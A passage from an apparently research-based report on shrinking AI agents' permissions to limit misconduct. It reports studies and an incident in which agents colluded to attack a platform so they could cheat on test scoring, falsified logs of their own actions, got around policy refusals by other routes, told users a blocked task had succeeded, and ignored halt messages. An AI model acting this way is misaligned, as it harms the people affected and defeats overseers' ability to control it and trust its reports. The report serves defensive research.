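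A time limit doesn't stop an agent that means to misuse a permission from doing so at step 1, when it still has all of them. The limit might also encourage haste. Suppose the payment permission ends after step 10 and the agent finds the invoice at step 8. It can finish the task only by paying before it reads the remaining emails, one of which might correct the amount. If developers rewarded agents for finishing tasks under such limits, the agents might learn to act first and check later. This worry is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. Issuing the permission for one call at the time of payment avoids the problem, because the agent has no payment permission to use early.

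A trust score misses conduct that looks like ordinary business, such as the split bill. It is only as reliable as the records behind it, so the monitor has to keep its own log where the agent can't change it. A harm budget counts every payment against its limit, whatever the purpose, but the agent can still do anything that fits within that limit.

### Misconduct without an attacker

The clearest case from 2026 is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers what OpenAI's agents did during a cybersecurity test in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the platform without any outsider telling them to.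 They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, and they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

A fence might not have helped, because the agents were reading text from other agents, and a monitor could treat that text as untrusted only if it had information that the agents could exchange messages. A time limit might have interrupted some of the work, since almost three days passed between the first message and the attack. But new agents kept arriving, and earlier ones passed on what they had learned. Even if the limits on each run allow only a small amount of harm, 700 agents could together do a lot.

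METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. That is a good reason to keep a monitor's records out of agents' reach. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that the investigation did not cover how effective safeguards were. The incident therefore shows what agents may do without an attacker, but not whether shrinking their authority would have stopped them.

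The risk of misconduct also depends on the model. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of runs and a cheaper one in 50%. Over 200 independent runs, the first would have about an 87% chance of cheating at least once, and the second would cheat in about 100 of them. A company that switched to the cheaper model would raise its risk many times over, even if it kept the agent's permissions the same.

### What agents do after a refusal

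Taking permissions away causes more refusals, so the protection depends partly on how agents react to them. *Permission Denied (2026)* measured these reactions in coding agents. Under a strict policy, 675 of 2,051 runs included at least one blocked action. Agents that ran into a network restriction did so 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for actions that needed higher privileges. Repeated attempts aren't necessarily misconduct, since retrying a failed connection is normal.

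Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, tested whether agents bring about a forbidden result another way after being refused. They ran nine low-cost models through 43 scenarios with no attacker, for a total of 23,056 runs. The software refused the agent's first attempt and gave a policy as the reason, but left another tool available that could produce the same result.

| What the agent was told | Share of runs that reached the result anyway |
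| --- | --- |
| A technical fault had occurred | 17% to 67%, depending on the model |
| A policy forbade the action | 3% to 30% |
| A policy forbade the action, with a sentence of recovery advice | 46% to 100% for seven models, 3% and 17% for the other two |

All nine models were less likely to continue after a policy refusal than after a fault, so they clearly responded to the reason for the refusal. But one sentence of advice, of the kind developers write to help agents recover from errors, often undid this. With the advice, the models were no less likely to carry out forbidden actions when the risk was high. They carried out 62% of the high-risk ones and 48% of the low-risk ones, although only three scenarios were low-risk.

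In a smaller test with real software, GPT-4o-mini respected the refusal in all ten runs without the advice but got around it in nine of the ten runs with the advice. In all nine, it told the user that the task had succeeded and didn't mention the refusal.

This complicates telling an agent what to do after a refusal. If the office agent can't pay because it hasn't looked up the vendor, telling it to check the company's records is harmless, since the monitor will still check the payment. But telling it to try the accounts department's agent could restore the authority the monitor just removed.

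Lian and colleagues found that the software around the model could prevent most of the problem. On four models, removing the advice from policy refusals lowered the rate for high-risk actions from 63% to 18%. When the software also recorded the results it had forbidden and blocked other routes to them, the rate fell to zero in their tests. Agents still recovered from 82% of technical faults, compared with 83% without the defence. ClawSentry's record of refused actions serves a similar purpose. Both methods require the company to describe the result it wants to prevent, which is harder than naming a tool.

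Refusing an agent's request can also lead it to break a rule, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. In July, many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that turned out to be impossible. If a limit on an agent's authority makes its task impossible, the agent should have an acceptable way to stop and report, and its software shouldn't keep prompting it to finish.

Asking an agent to stop is unreliable. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent a halt message to agents partway through a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ignored it in all 40 runs, including 20 in which they acknowledged it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. When the surrounding software ended the run instead, all 120 runs across six models stopped. These are older models, and newer ones may be more cooperative, but ending a run through software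 didn't require the agent to cooperate.

### Limits that don't depend on intent

The most useful limits against misalignment are those that don't depend on why the agent acts. If the office agent can make only one payment per run, of up to 1,000 euros and to an approved vendor, that limit holds whether the agent is following an attacker, trying to please the worker or pursuing some aim of its own. But 200 such runs a week could together pay out 200,000 euros, so the company also needs a limit across runs.

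Removing permissions early also leaves the agent with less to collect. An agent that loses access to the customer database after its one legitimate query can't return for the rest of the records. A credential it finds or saves is less useful if it expires when the task ends. Early removal matters most when harm takes several steps, or when agents pass things on to one another, as they did in July. It doesn't erase what the agent has already read, and it does little to prevent a single destructive call.

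Both benefits follow from how the limits work, but there is little experimental evidence of their size. The studies of misconduct without an attacker didn't compare agents whose permissions shrank during the run with agents that kept theirs. Tests of fences, AgentCap and Progent mostly used injected instructions. A direct test could give the same models tasks that tempt them to break a rule and vary only the permissions: fixed for the whole run, ending after a set time, falling with a trust score, or issued for one call. It would need to measure when agents break the rule as well as how often, since a time limit could reduce late violations and increase early ones. It would also need to count harm done through the tools agents still had, since a limit could appear to work when agents had only switched to other tools to do the same harm.
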